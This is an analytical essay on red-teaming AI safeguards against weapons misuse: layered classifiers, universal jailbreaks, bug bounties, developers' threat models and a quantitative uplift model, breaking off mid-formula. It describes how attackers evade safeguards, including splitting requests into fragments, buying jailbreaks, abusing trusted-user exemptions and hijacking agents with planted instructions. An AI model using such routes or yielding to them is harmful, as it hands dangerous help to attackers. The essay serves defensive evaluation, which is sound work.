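# Red-teaming AI safeguards: can a determined malicious user with weeks of access extract dangerous information?

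## What safeguard red-teaming is and what it tests

Safeguard red-teaming is security testing in which people pose as malicious users and try to get dangerous help from an AI system that should refuse to give it. This help mostly concerns biological and chemical weapons and attacks on computer systems. Safeguards are the measures meant to prevent such misuse, ranging from training the model to refuse to banning accounts. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a red team as people who are paid or given some other incentive to show a developer, safely, that they can evade those measures.

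The red team plays the part of a misuse actor, a hypothetical attacker with bad intent, an ordinary account and weeks to keep trying. One refusal is weak evidence that the safeguards would stop this attacker, who can reword the question and try again the next day. The tests therefore have to establish whether the safeguards hold up against sustained effort, and whether anyone at the company would notice the attempts while they were happening.

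### From war games to language models

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in red-teaming to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency applied the idea to computer security, using teams to probe the defences of classified systems. By the 1990s, organisations were hiring "tiger teams" of experts for similar work.

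*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed extending red-teaming to AI, and raised the question of what skills it takes to undermine an AI system and how common those skills are. Ganguli and colleagues published *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* in 2022. ChatGPT came out that November, and less than a year later the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what Majumdar and colleagues describe as the largest AI red-teaming exercise at that point.

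Red-teaming narrowed as it spread from the military to AI companies. Majumdar and colleagues complain that AI companies mostly attack a finished model, whereas military red teams challenged a plan's assumptions before anyone acted on it. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) points out that red-teaming also reassures the public, governments and investors, which gives a company reasons to run an exercise beyond wanting to know what it finds.

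### Three tests under one name

The term "red-teaming" now covers so much that *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) lists questions to ask about any such exercise, including which artifact it tests, what counts as success and which threat model it probes. A threat model is a written account of who might attack, with what resources, how and why. Red-teaming for dangerous knowledge can mean three different tests, depending on the artifact, and press coverage and company announcements easily confuse them.

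In a capability test, evaluators find out whether a model can give dangerous help. The test is best suited to a helpful-only model, a version the developer has trained to answer every request and left without safeguards. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists the usual methods: automated question sets, sessions in which experts probe the model, and trials with human participants. One such set, the Virology Capabilities Test, has 322 questions on laboratory know-how, written by PhD-level virologists. The result helps the developer decide how much protection to give the public version. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It limited direct access to that model to vetted users and kept its existing biological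 safeguards on the sibling model, Fable 5.1.

A safeguard test starts with a model that has dangerous knowledge. The red team tries to extract that knowledge through the system as customers will get it, and graders compare each answer with what the helpful-only model, a version without safeguards, would have said. On Clymer and colleagues' scale, 0 means no help and 1 means as much help as the helpful-only model gives. The UK government's AI Security Institute keeps this work separate from its measurement of capabilities and has published separate guidance for it, *Principles for safeguard evaluation*.

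Red-teaming should also test whether the developer notices an attack and acts on it. Clymer and colleagues recommend running this test separately, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for weaknesses. In their design, the main red team keeps its accounts, but every ban the system would have imposed adds hours to the team's recorded time. A second team works out how long a banned person would need to regain access.

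A good result on one test does not imply a good result on the others. A model that knows nothing dangerous is harmless even if its safeguards are weak. Safeguards that hold for a day may fail within a month if nobody reads the logs, and a company that reliably bans attackers may still ban them only after they have the information they wanted. In the strict sense, safeguard red-teaming means the safeguard test and the detection test, whose results are judged against those of the capability test.

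Evaluators describe how much a leaked answer matters in terms of uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with the AI system than with other tools. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises red-team exercises for ending as soon as harmful text appears and for rarely showing what a motivated person could have done with an ordinary web search.

Developers and governments do not agree on the comparison either. The UK's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, compared AI systems with existing tools such as internet search. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) measures harm against the tools attackers had in 2023. However, Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, from the summer of 2026, uses whatever tools exist at the time of the rating. It gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. A model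 that found the flaw for an attacker that month would have helped a great deal, but the same output would be worth nothing today because every scanner detects the flaw. With a moving baseline, a jailbreak is rated less dangerous as rival models improve, which does not happen with a baseline fixed in 2023. Evaluators using different baselines can therefore disagree about whether the same leaked answer matters.

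### One request, layer by layer

Anthropic planned its protections in layers, each meant to catch misuse that the previous one missed, such as a user asking for one step in making a chemical weapon. OpenAI describes much the same arrangement for its own models.

Before releasing a model, developers train it to refuse requests for dangerous information. This refusal training stops direct requests but often fails against a jailbreak, which is an input or strategy that gets a model to answer what its safeguards should block. In 2025 Anthropic acknowledged that many publicly known jailbreaks got around the refusals of most models then available.

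Developers therefore put a classifier guard in front of the model. This is a separate AI system, usually a smaller one, that reads each request in real time and blocks the dangerous ones. Anthropic trains its guards on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what the model may and may not help with. When a guard flags a request to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, the system hands the request to a weaker model instead of simply refusing it.

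An input guard has only the text of a request, which may not reveal its purpose. For example, scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) warns that sophisticated actors know how to pass off dangerous tasks as ordinary research. A developer can compensate by also blocking requests that are probably innocent, but this annoys legitimate users, so the boundary between blocked and allowed requests changes over time. A red-team result describes that boundary as it was on the day of the test. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, and an update in August 2026 cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85 per cent.

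A request that clears the input guard reaches the model, which has been trained to refuse harmful requests. For users it has flagged as potentially high risk, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests (those that could serve good or harmful ends).

If the model does answer, an output classifier reads the answer together with the request and blocks the answer if it is dangerous. The classifier can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-sounding question. It is much worse at catching a dangerous request split into fragments, because the answers are dangerous only when combined.

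Some time after the user has either obtained the answer or failed to, heavier classifiers review the logs. Anthropic notes that these can outperform the real-time guards because they do not face the same limits on speed and computing cost. They cannot retract an answer the user already has, but they can help stop later requests and alert the developer that a jailbreak exists.

The last safeguard is action against the user's account. In Clymer and colleagues' worked example, a user who keeps making suspicious requests gets a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban, and in egregious cases a human reviewer reports the person to the authorities. A determined user may open another account after a ban unless the developer checks identities. A ban also helps little if the attacker is using a trusted-user exemption, which lets a vetted customer use the model without some of the safeguards.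 Anthropic lists dishonest applicants and stolen access keys among the routes it has to watch.

Classifier guards check an exchange as it happens, and the only layers that cover days or weeks are log review and account history. Testers who send the guards single questions therefore largely fail to test what a patient attacker could do.

### What weeks of access change

Persistence greatly improves an attacker's chance of success. If, for illustration, each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent, after 100 independent attempts, and above 99 per cent after 500. If each attempt also has a 4 per cent chance of ending in a ban, the attacker gets through before being banned only one time in five. But if a new account takes only a few minutes to open, the attacker can use five accounts and raise the chance to about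 67 per cent. In this toy case, the difficulty of getting back in after a ban protects the system as much as the quality of the guards does.

Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker can learn something from each refusal about what the safeguards block and use it to improve later attempts. The attacker can also break a task into parts, or wait for someone else to find a jailbreak. Once a model is public, far more people than any red team could include look for ways past its safeguards, many of them for amusement, and some post what they find. Clymer and colleagues conclude that a realistic red team must be free to search the internet for other people's jailbreaks during the test, and to buy them on black markets if a malicious user could afford to.

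Anthropic assumes that a non-expert would need dozens of answers to build a weapon, in which case one successful jailbreak would rarely be enough. This is why developers worry most about the universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works across most dangerous questions in a field. Some definitions are stricter than others. Clymer and colleagues require a mechanical recipe that turns any question into one the model answers as fully as it would without safeguards. Anthropic treats universality and quality as matters of degree, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts jailbreaks into three kinds: minor ones, which unblock things that are very unlikely to do harm; narrow harmful ones; and universal ones. Whether a jailbreak is universal can determine whether it counts as a safeguard failure. When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections, the stricter set it first applied to a model in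 May 2025, it said they did not aim to stop non-universal jailbreaks or the leak of single, commonly available facts.

A long attack also gives the defender time to respond. Every attempt leaves a trace in the logs, and a developer who learns of a jailbreak can retrain the safeguards against it. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues does so every 24 hours. An attacker who can use only a few answers a day might then lose the jailbreak long before finishing the project. Anthropic similarly argues that a lone attacker could keep using a privately discovered universal jailbreak for weeks only by finding it well before all the bounty hunters and hobbyists who are looking for one. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on many people looking and reporting what they find to the company. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust, so the realistic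 aims are to delay attackers, make attacks harder and detect them.

### Who does the testing

Company teams know the system best and can test it before anyone outside sees it, but they also have the greatest conflict of interest. Clymer and colleagues point out that employees may own shares in the developer and may not want to delay a release. They add that testers of any kind grow bored and stop looking for new attacks.

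Contractors can be more independent of the company's interests if it pays them in the right way. The same paper suggests a flat wage with a bonus for successful evasion, no company shares, and the removal of anyone who does much worse than the rest. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how the contractor Scale AI scores the user's request separately from the model's response, and also counts the refusal of a legitimate request as a failure. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) presents an alliance through which Microsoft works with universities and regional experts.

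A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report a working jailbreak. In 2025 Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for universal jailbreaks in the weapons field, with the most money for the broadest and most detailed ones. It estimated that a skilled tester might need 50 hours, which makes the top payment worth $520 an hour. Bounty hunters have no reason to go easy on the system because they are paid only if they succeed. But they can quit whenever the work no longer seems worthwhile, so a month without reports may mean that the safeguards are strong or that people have stopped testing them. Anthropic therefore plans to track how many people are actively trying and whether jailbreaks sell for more elsewhere.

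Government institutes have no product to sell. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes a staff of roughly 100 at the AI Security Institute. Those below the senior leaders earn up to £145,000, and many turned down far larger packages at AI companies. Co-founder Ian Hogarth sold a stake in Anthropic after joining. The institute's independence is still limited, because it has no regulatory power, receives no information about how companies train their top models, and shares a lot of its research only with certain agencies and companies. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has a budget of about $10 million for the year and has also tested Fable 5's safeguards.

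Independent groups choose their own targets and can publish comparisons that no developer would commission. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four companies' models under identical conditions. Outside findings can have serious consequences for the developer. After Amazon researchers reported a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, the US government imposed export controls and Anthropic suspended the model for all users for more than two weeks, although Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor.

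Testers in all of these groups must obey the law, so they cannot try some methods a real attacker could use, such as using a stolen identity to get back in after a ban. For such methods, Clymer and colleagues rely instead on expert estimates of how long each would take.

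## How developers define the attacker, and which attackers they leave out

AI companies define the attacker a red team will imitate in written risk arguments, which combine a threat model with reasons why the safeguards should hold. These documents contain more reasoning than data, but they matter as evidence because companies use them to decide which test results count as failures. Anthropic published a detailed one in May 2025 to justify its ASL-3 protections.

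### The promise to resist persistent misuse

The ASL-3 protections come from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy that ties the precautions the company must take to a model's capabilities. Under the version then in force, a model needed the protections if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic had not established that its new model, Claude Opus 4, was this capable, but it could no longer rule this out, so it applied the protections as a precaution. Anthropic's later *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the attackers the company had in mind as having "relatively modest resources and expertise".

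The policy required Anthropic to make such a model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists seven criteria for this, from mapping the threats to vetting trusted users. The red-teaming criterion requires Anthropic to show that "threat actors with realistic access levels and resources" are highly unlikely to consistently extract information that makes them much more able to cause a catastrophe than other available tools would.

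In the criterion, "realistic" limits the attacker's budget, "consistently" allows for an occasional leak, and "greatly" means that the leak has to matter. The criterion doesn't specify the number of testing hours, the testers' level of access or a pass mark. Anthropic explains that a sensible pass mark depends on factors such as how well the company monitors use and how fast it fixes jailbreaks. It adds that some systems may be unable to pass. Safeguards are probably easy to remove if a developer publishes a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the model) or lets untrusted customers retrain it without supervision.

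Anthropic acknowledged that people could reasonably read the standard in different ways. It chose a qualitative reading because, it said, nobody has solid real-world statistics on AI-assisted attacks of this kind, so a numerical target would have no basis. Under this reading, Anthropic must identify the most likely paths by which AI could help individuals obtain a CBRN weapon and put "significant obstacles" in those paths. It need not guard every conceivable path, and the obstacles need not work every time. In support, Anthropic cites the policy's provisions for monitoring and rapid repair, which imply that defences will sometimes fail. It also argues that almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak when it made the promise, and that it understood its promise as a commitment to end that situation.

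The reading is defensible, and red teams can test whether a company meets it. But it is weaker than the phrase "persistent attempts" suggests, because a company can satisfy it by making jailbreaks rare, even if a skilled and patient attacker can still find one. Anthropic wrote the standard, interpreted it and judged its own compliance, and it published the interpretation in the same document as the favourable verdict.

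### Dozens of questions over weeks or months

Anthropic's argument depends on the assumption that a non-expert would need substantial help from the model throughout the work, amounting to dozens of queries over weeks or months. The company inferred this after consulting Deloitte and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and drawing on a workshop organised by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It concluded from these discussions that making the weapons it worries about takes a lot of knowledge and skill, that attempts often fail, and that the work frequently has one or more bottleneck steps.

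Because of this assumption, the testing targets universal jailbreaks. The answers also have to be detailed and correct enough to guide real work, so the jailbreak must preserve the model's capabilities. Some jailbreaks get past the safeguards but leave the model vague or error-prone, and Anthropic considers these much less dangerous. Finally, the jailbreak has to keep working for as long as the project lasts. Anthropic calls a method that is both universal and capability-preserving a "highly effective universal jailbreak". For the same reason, participants in its bug bounty work on a set of eight biology questions instead of a single one.

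Anthropic also assumes that the attacker wants the kind of weapon the classifier guards cover. It thinks attackers who fit both assumptions very probably account for most of the risk. It promised to watch for evidence against the assumptions, such as a change in how long an attacker needs access, and to investigate and act within 30 days if a change could seriously weaken the argument.

### Seven ways to get persistent help

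Under these assumptions, Anthropic considered seven ways an attacker might get sustained help from its models. It judged the most likely to be a publicly known jailbreak, one that anybody could find with a web search. It expected such jailbreaks to be rare for several reasons. Intensive red-teaming had found very few, and all of those appeared to weaken the model. Bounty hunters and hired intelligence firms would probably alert the company to a new one, and it could usually fix the vulnerability quickly. Fixes also tended to protect against other kinds of jailbreaks. Anthropic did not rule out public jailbreaks, and it forecast how often one would be available.

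It also argued that few people would bother to look, because the guards blocked only a narrow range of topics and legitimate researchers could apply for an exemption. That argument is now weaker, because the near-total block on biology questions at Fable 5's launch gave many more people a motive to get around the guards. Anthropic also wrote that it expected attackers who could profit from cyberattacks to try to get past that model's protections.

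An attacker might instead find a universal jailbreak and keep it secret. Anthropic thought this unlikely in 2025 because the attacker would have to be well ahead of everyone else who was looking. It thought buying one on the black market was even less likely. The seller would also have to be ahead of everyone else, and would have to sell only to people who would not report the jailbreak for the bounty. The attacker would have to be among those few buyers and accept the risk of exposure. But these conditions are less independent than they sound, because a seller who wants a high price has good reason to keep the buyers few and discreet.

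The fourth route is to abuse a trusted-user exemption. To counter this, Anthropic relied on its vetting, its monitoring of exempt customers and leaked access keys, and the security it requires of those customers.

Two further routes involve stealing the model's weights, which would let someone run the model without safeguards or monitoring. The thief might be the person who wants the weapon, or might make an unprotected copy widely available. Anthropic believed that its security would stop the vast majority of thieves, and that it would notice a widely available copy and have it shut down. The second claim is harder to accept, because people who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

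The last route needs no jailbreak, because the attacker asks questions that look harmless and assembles the answers. Anthropic thought this unlikely to work because it had designed its classifiers to block it. This is the weakest of the seven arguments, because it relies on what the classifiers were designed to do rather than on test results, and such classifiers are known to be vulnerable to requests split into fragments.

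### What the company changed in 2026

Anthropic now reviews these arguments in periodic risk reports. In the first, *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, it judged the overall risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". Several of the supporting judgements had become more cautious. Anthropic now called it "plausible" that an attacker would find a private jailbreak, which it had earlier considered unlikely, and it no longer stressed the race against bounty hunters. It noted that extensive red-teaming had found only a limited number of universal jailbreaks, that most of them seemed to weaken the model significantly, and that many exploited overlapping weaknesses, so fixing one might also stop others not yet found.

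Abuse of exemptions had become unlikely "though not implausible", and Anthropic expected to grant more exemptions. In 2025 it had said that stealing the weights would be very challenging for "the vast majority" of attackers, but it now said "the majority". It had also given less priority to reviewing logs after the fact because the results were not "actionable enough to prioritize".

The list had grown to eight routes, and Anthropic blacked out the new seventh one entirely. Harmless-looking questions moved to eighth place, and the company now expected the classifiers' design to "limit the effectiveness" of such tactics, where it had previously expected the design to block them. Anthropic cites public safety for several other redactions in the same chapter, and it has an obvious reason not to publish a way past its safeguards. But the overall verdict depends partly on how likely the seventh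 route is, which outside readers cannot judge.

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that the February list had missed a route. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), outside vendors had recruited about 50,000 people to give feedback on the models, and these people had been using them without the biological classifiers. Anthropic conceded that a malicious person could probably have got such a job, and that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It raised its rating of the February risk from very low to low. A retrospective search found no clearly concerning misuse.

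This list of routes omitted one that was already open to tens of thousands of people, and such a list is reassuring only if it is close to complete. The company argued that the gap probably did little harm because most of the conversations were short. As rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarises the reasoning, serious help with a bioweapon would take repeated interaction over weeks. That is also the central assumption of the company's original argument, so if it is wrong, both that argument and the assessment of the incident become weaker.

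In the August report, Anthropic also considered whether an outsider could hijack an exempt customer's AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, by planting instructions in material it reads. Anthropic rated serious help with a bioweapon by this route extremely unlikely. It argued that a reliable way to hijack agents would give criminals free use of expensive models for ordinary work, so somebody should already have built a business on it, and nobody appears to have done so. This evidence is indirect, but unlike most of the other arguments, it draws on what real attackers do.

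The routes also affect one another. According to rud.is, Anthropic has observed that stricter customer checks and other barriers make stealing the weights comparatively more attractive. An estimate for one route may therefore go out of date when the company closes another.

### Who and what fall outside

Anthropic "provisionally excluded" from its main analysis any threat that does not involve weeks or months of interaction with the model. It also acknowledged that its protection was weaker against approaches to CBRN weapons that it had not focused on. The standard covers all four kinds of weapon, but the first classifiers, in May 2025, covered only biological ones.

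By February 2026 Anthropic was giving priority to biological agents that could start a pandemic. It argued that a catastrophe with chemical weapons would probably take many smaller attacks, giving the authorities chances to intervene before the toll grew that high. This supports ranking pandemic agents above chemical weapons, but a single chemical attack could still be serious even if it fell below the level of harm the policy addresses.

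The ASL-3 rules on protecting the model weights do not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten non-state groups with comparable means, or insiders with privileged access. For the states and non-state groups, Anthropic reasoned that further testing should confirm that the model would add little to what they could already do. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a blog commentary on the August report, thezvi (2026) objects to a similar argument about known weapons, because making a difficult task much easier matters even for a group that could have managed it alone.

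The argument from limited benefit has also become harder to sustain as models have improved. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5, it judged that the underlying model fell short of the threshold for novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In February, a model met the threshold if it could "significantly help" such attackers create novel weapons. As The Next Web points out, Anthropic has since reworded the threshold, and a model now has to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In August, Anthropic's position was that its models may significantly help these attackers but do not meet the new threshold.

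The new wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the attacker more specifically, as a well-resourced team that might have millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading programmes. A model crosses the threshold if it lets this team do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Once a model crosses it, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses. In February its safeguards did not yet target novel weapons, partly because blocking everything relevant could seriously damage useful life-sciences research.

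In practice, the safeguards already go further than the formal threshold requires. When Anthropic explained Fable 5's biology restrictions in August 2026, it cited as one reason a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. It can therefore hardly treat the most capable attackers as irrelevant, but it has not promised that the safeguards would stop them.

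Cyberattack is the largest subject left out. rud.is notes that Anthropic's current policy has no threshold for it and that the August report has no chapter on it or formal rating for it, even though cyber incidents account for many of the changes in that report. thezvi understands that a cyberattack alone may not be catastrophic enough to include, but thinks the company has to deal with the danger anyway. Anthropic does so outside the policy. For Fable 5.1, it chose a wider safety margin for its cyber classifiers, accepting that they would block some harmless work, and reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

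A test built around the bioweapons novice would transfer badly to cyberattacks. Many people who attack computer systems are professionals, and a single working exploit can be valuable. Other kinds of misuse fit the ASL-3 attacker even less well. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) sorts the operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 into seven areas, including surveillance, fraud and influence campaigns. Only one of the seven, biological misuse, is plainly what the ASL-3 standard was written to prevent.

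### If a single session were enough

Suppose an attacker could get a usable plan in one evening and never needed the model again. The jailbreak would not have to be universal or keep working after that evening. Fixing it or banning the attacker the following week would be too late, although the logs might still help the police. Red-team results that report how long it takes to find a universal jailbreak would overstate the protection, which would depend on how likely the attacker is to get one good plan before the system cuts them off.

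In 2025 and again in February 2026, Anthropic raised the possibility that short interactions could give an attacker enough help, and said that it was "not in a position to have a confident view". It argued that someone with months to spend on a project is far more likely to benefit from continuing advice than from a single conversation. It added that its safeguards are also meant to block short requests, and that many jailbreaks seem to degrade the model's answers. It accepted that it could be less confident in its safeguards if short interactions were enough.

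The first reply does not settle the matter, because one conversation can be useful enough even if continuing advice is more useful. thezvi argues that an attacker may be stuck on only one or a few bottlenecks, which a single exchange might get them past. Anthropic itself describes the work as having frequent bottleneck steps, which makes the objection harder to dismiss. It applies most to people who already have some training, and less to complete beginners, who would presumably get stuck in many places.

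How far a written plan would take a novice depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing a thing and cannot easily get from instructions. The plan is most of what the novice needs if making a pathogen takes little of this skill, but if it takes a great deal, the novice will fail at the bench and have to return with questions. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. One of its cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. The case shows that a determined individual can sometimes master difficult laboratory work, but explosives chemistry is only loosely comparable to growing viruses. Anthropic lists experts' disagreement about tacit knowledge as one reason for its uncertainty,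 along with doubts about attackers' skills and the need to test models on harmless substitutes for the real tasks.

The company said it would look for changes in the threat by consulting experts and monitoring traffic on its platforms. The experts could well find that the assumption is wrong. Monitoring is less likely to show this, since an attacker who needs only one conversation generates little traffic.

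### How much outsiders can check

One of the seven ASL-3 criteria required Anthropic to make "a compelling case" that it had sufficiently mapped the threats. In its table of evidence for each criterion, Anthropic wrote that the details of its threat models are "internal only". It explained elsewhere that publishing them might encourage the misuse it wants to prevent. This is a serious concern, because a good threat model would describe the easiest ways to do great harm.

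Outsiders can check whether the argument is coherent and whether the tests match its assumptions, but not why the company chose dozens of queries rather than five, which weapons it analysed, or whether its test questions represent the steps where a novice would get stuck. Nor could anyone outside the company have known that the feedback contractors' traffic ran without classifiers, so even a careful reader in February could not have caught their omission. Anthropic found the mistake and published a correction, which reflects well on its candour but also shows how much the public has to take on trust.

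A company can reduce this problem by showing the secret material to outside reviewers. Anthropic has done so with METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a non-public supplement and on an earlier review in which METR had seen five passages missing from the public version. The updated review covered the automation of research, not chemical and biological weapons. A body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review for the August report, but The Next Web reports that it did not.

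### Other companies and the law

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also define a particular attacker, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists their definitions alongside those of ten other companies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires strong safeguards before release if a model can give meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats to a "novice", defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Anthropic's policy describes almost the same person, but OpenAI measures the help against the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's baseline is 2023. OpenAI sets a higher threshold for models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, and it requires safeguards for these even while the model is being developed.

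Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines the attacker by resources rather than training. Its threshold is a model that helps "low to medium resourced actors" enough to add to expected harm at a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. This definition covers an unemployed virologist, who has little money but a lot of expertise, while OpenAI's category of novice does not. Microsoft rates help for a person with a STEM education as high risk and help for a low-skilled person as critical. Meta refers to "small cells" of people with low or moderate skill.

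These definitions determine when a company must add safeguards. They do not directly specify how good the safeguards must be, and none specifies how long the attacker keeps trying. Anthropic's figure of weeks or months comes from its supporting argument, not from the threshold. The frameworks also differ in which threats they cover. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's both include cyberattacks, as did the version of Anthropic's policy that METR compared.

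The legal rules leave the choice of attacker largely to the companies. Under Measure 4.1 of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories must define measurable tiers of systemic risk in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not reached. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Neither provision specifies how skilled, rich or patient the attacker should be. But the Californian law requires developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so a company that describes its attacker there is legally bound by its own description.

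Anthropic covers its obligations under that law in separate compliance documents, and its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the industry should do. For known chemical and biological weapons, the policy recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and relatively small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard continuously but offers no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting. For novel weapons, the recommended standard is that even well-resourced and well-staffed attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak the models reliably. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally, because if one developer paused to meet them while its rivals continued, the least careful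 companies might set the pace.

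## Turning hours of effort into an estimate of risk

A red team usually reports its results in hours. One tester, for example, might need 50 hours to find a way past the safeguards. Whether that is enough protection depends on how many real attackers there are, how long they would keep trying, and how much the answers would help them. In May 2025, Clymer and colleagues published a method for combining these quantities. They present it as a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's risk is below a stated level. The developer and the numbers in their example are hypothetical.

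### Five steps and a pass mark

The method builds on the *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which the UK AI Security Institute had published that February. The institute asks developers to first state what their safeguards must achieve, against whom and under what assumptions. The developer then lists its safeguards, including those that keep attackers from getting access and those that keep the other safeguards working over time. Next it gathers evidence that they work, from red-teaming, fixed sets of test questions or automated attacks, and has outsiders collect or review some of it. It also plans regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks appear after release. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan justify its claim, ideally after showing the reasoning to outside critics.

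The five steps organise the evidence but do not define a passing result. The AI Security Institute helped to write the safety case to fill this gap, and its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (2025) presents the safety case as one possible way to get from test results to decisions about release.

In the safety case, the developer has to show that its safeguards keep expected harm below a threshold, such as a number of deaths or an amount of financial damage per year. The developer sets this threshold by assigning numbers to the qualitative risk levels in its own safety framework. It can't argue that the model is too weak to matter, because capability tests have already shown that the model could give dangerous help without safeguards.

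The argument works only if the assistant could add that much risk through just one particular pathway to harm. The safeguards must keep the risk on that pathway below the threshold, and the developer must watch for new jailbreaks and respond to them. The safeguards the red team tested must also be no stronger than the ones customers encounter, and they must stay in place. This last condition can fail however good the red team is. Anthropic's feedback contractors, for example, used its models for eleven months without the biological classifiers.

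### The evasion-cost curve

The developer first has experts write a set of dangerous requests, which should cover every stage of the pathway in roughly the proportions a real attacker would need. If some requests are too hazardous to show even to a red team, the developer can substitute safer ones, provided it has trained the safeguards to refuse them just as thoroughly. The people who build the safeguards should not see the set, because they might fit the safeguards to those particular requests.

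The attacker in the example has little or no relevant experience, has less than $30,000 and spends more than two weeks on the attempt. The red-teamers should on average be more skilled than this person and have at least as much money and information about the safeguards. They may reword a request, break it into parts or start with whichever requests look easiest. A real attacker would need the answers in a certain order, so letting the red-teamers choose the order makes evasion look easier than it would be for the attacker.

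The comparison with an average attacker is a weak point because one unusually skilled person can post a jailbreak for others to use. Clymer and colleagues address this by continuing the evaluation after release, for example as a bug bounty, so that a jailbreak found by anyone can lower the estimate of the effort required.

The rules for submitting answers also affect the result. An attacker who acts on a wrong answer loses time, so the most realistic design penalises testers heavily for submitting one. The safety case uses a more lenient design, in which testers can submit every five minutes without penalty and learn their score each time, so unlike real attackers they can reliably tell when an answer is correct. The developer could even give testers the right answers in advance. It would then no longer matter if some testers already knew answers from earlier rounds, but the developer would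 have to stop testers from getting the model to repeat answers they had typed in.

Each tester's results form a curve of requests answered against time spent. The developer adds the estimated time lost to account bans, which it tests separately. It then combines the curves and extends the trend beyond the test period. Clymer and colleagues prefer continuous testing partly because this extrapolation is difficult.

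### The uplift model

The next stage turns the curve into expected harm. For any version of the assistant, the yearly risk is:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The symbols have these meanings:

- R is the expected harm per year.
- a is the expected number of attempts per year.
- D is the expected damage from one successful attempt.
- t is the time an attacker invests in an attempt.
- p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker invests time t.
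- f(t) describes how attackers' willingness to invest time is spread, so that it is large at the values of t that many of them would choose.

The integral, taken over all possible values of t from zero upwards, is the average chance of success across all attackers. The developer calculates it with three different curves for p(t). The curve p_none applies if nobody has the assistant, p_pre if people have it without safeguards, and p_post if they have it with safeguards. Experts estimate p_none from the difficulty of the task, and use the results of capability tests to estimate p_pre. The uplift is the harm the protected assistant adds to what would happen anyway:

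U = R_post − R_none

The paper's formula for R_none contains p_pre, which must be a mistake, because by the paper's own definitions it should be p_none. Taken literally, the formula would mean subtracting the harm done by an unprotected assistant, so the uplift could only be zero or negative if the safeguards delayed anyone at all.

The red team's results come in through p_post:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

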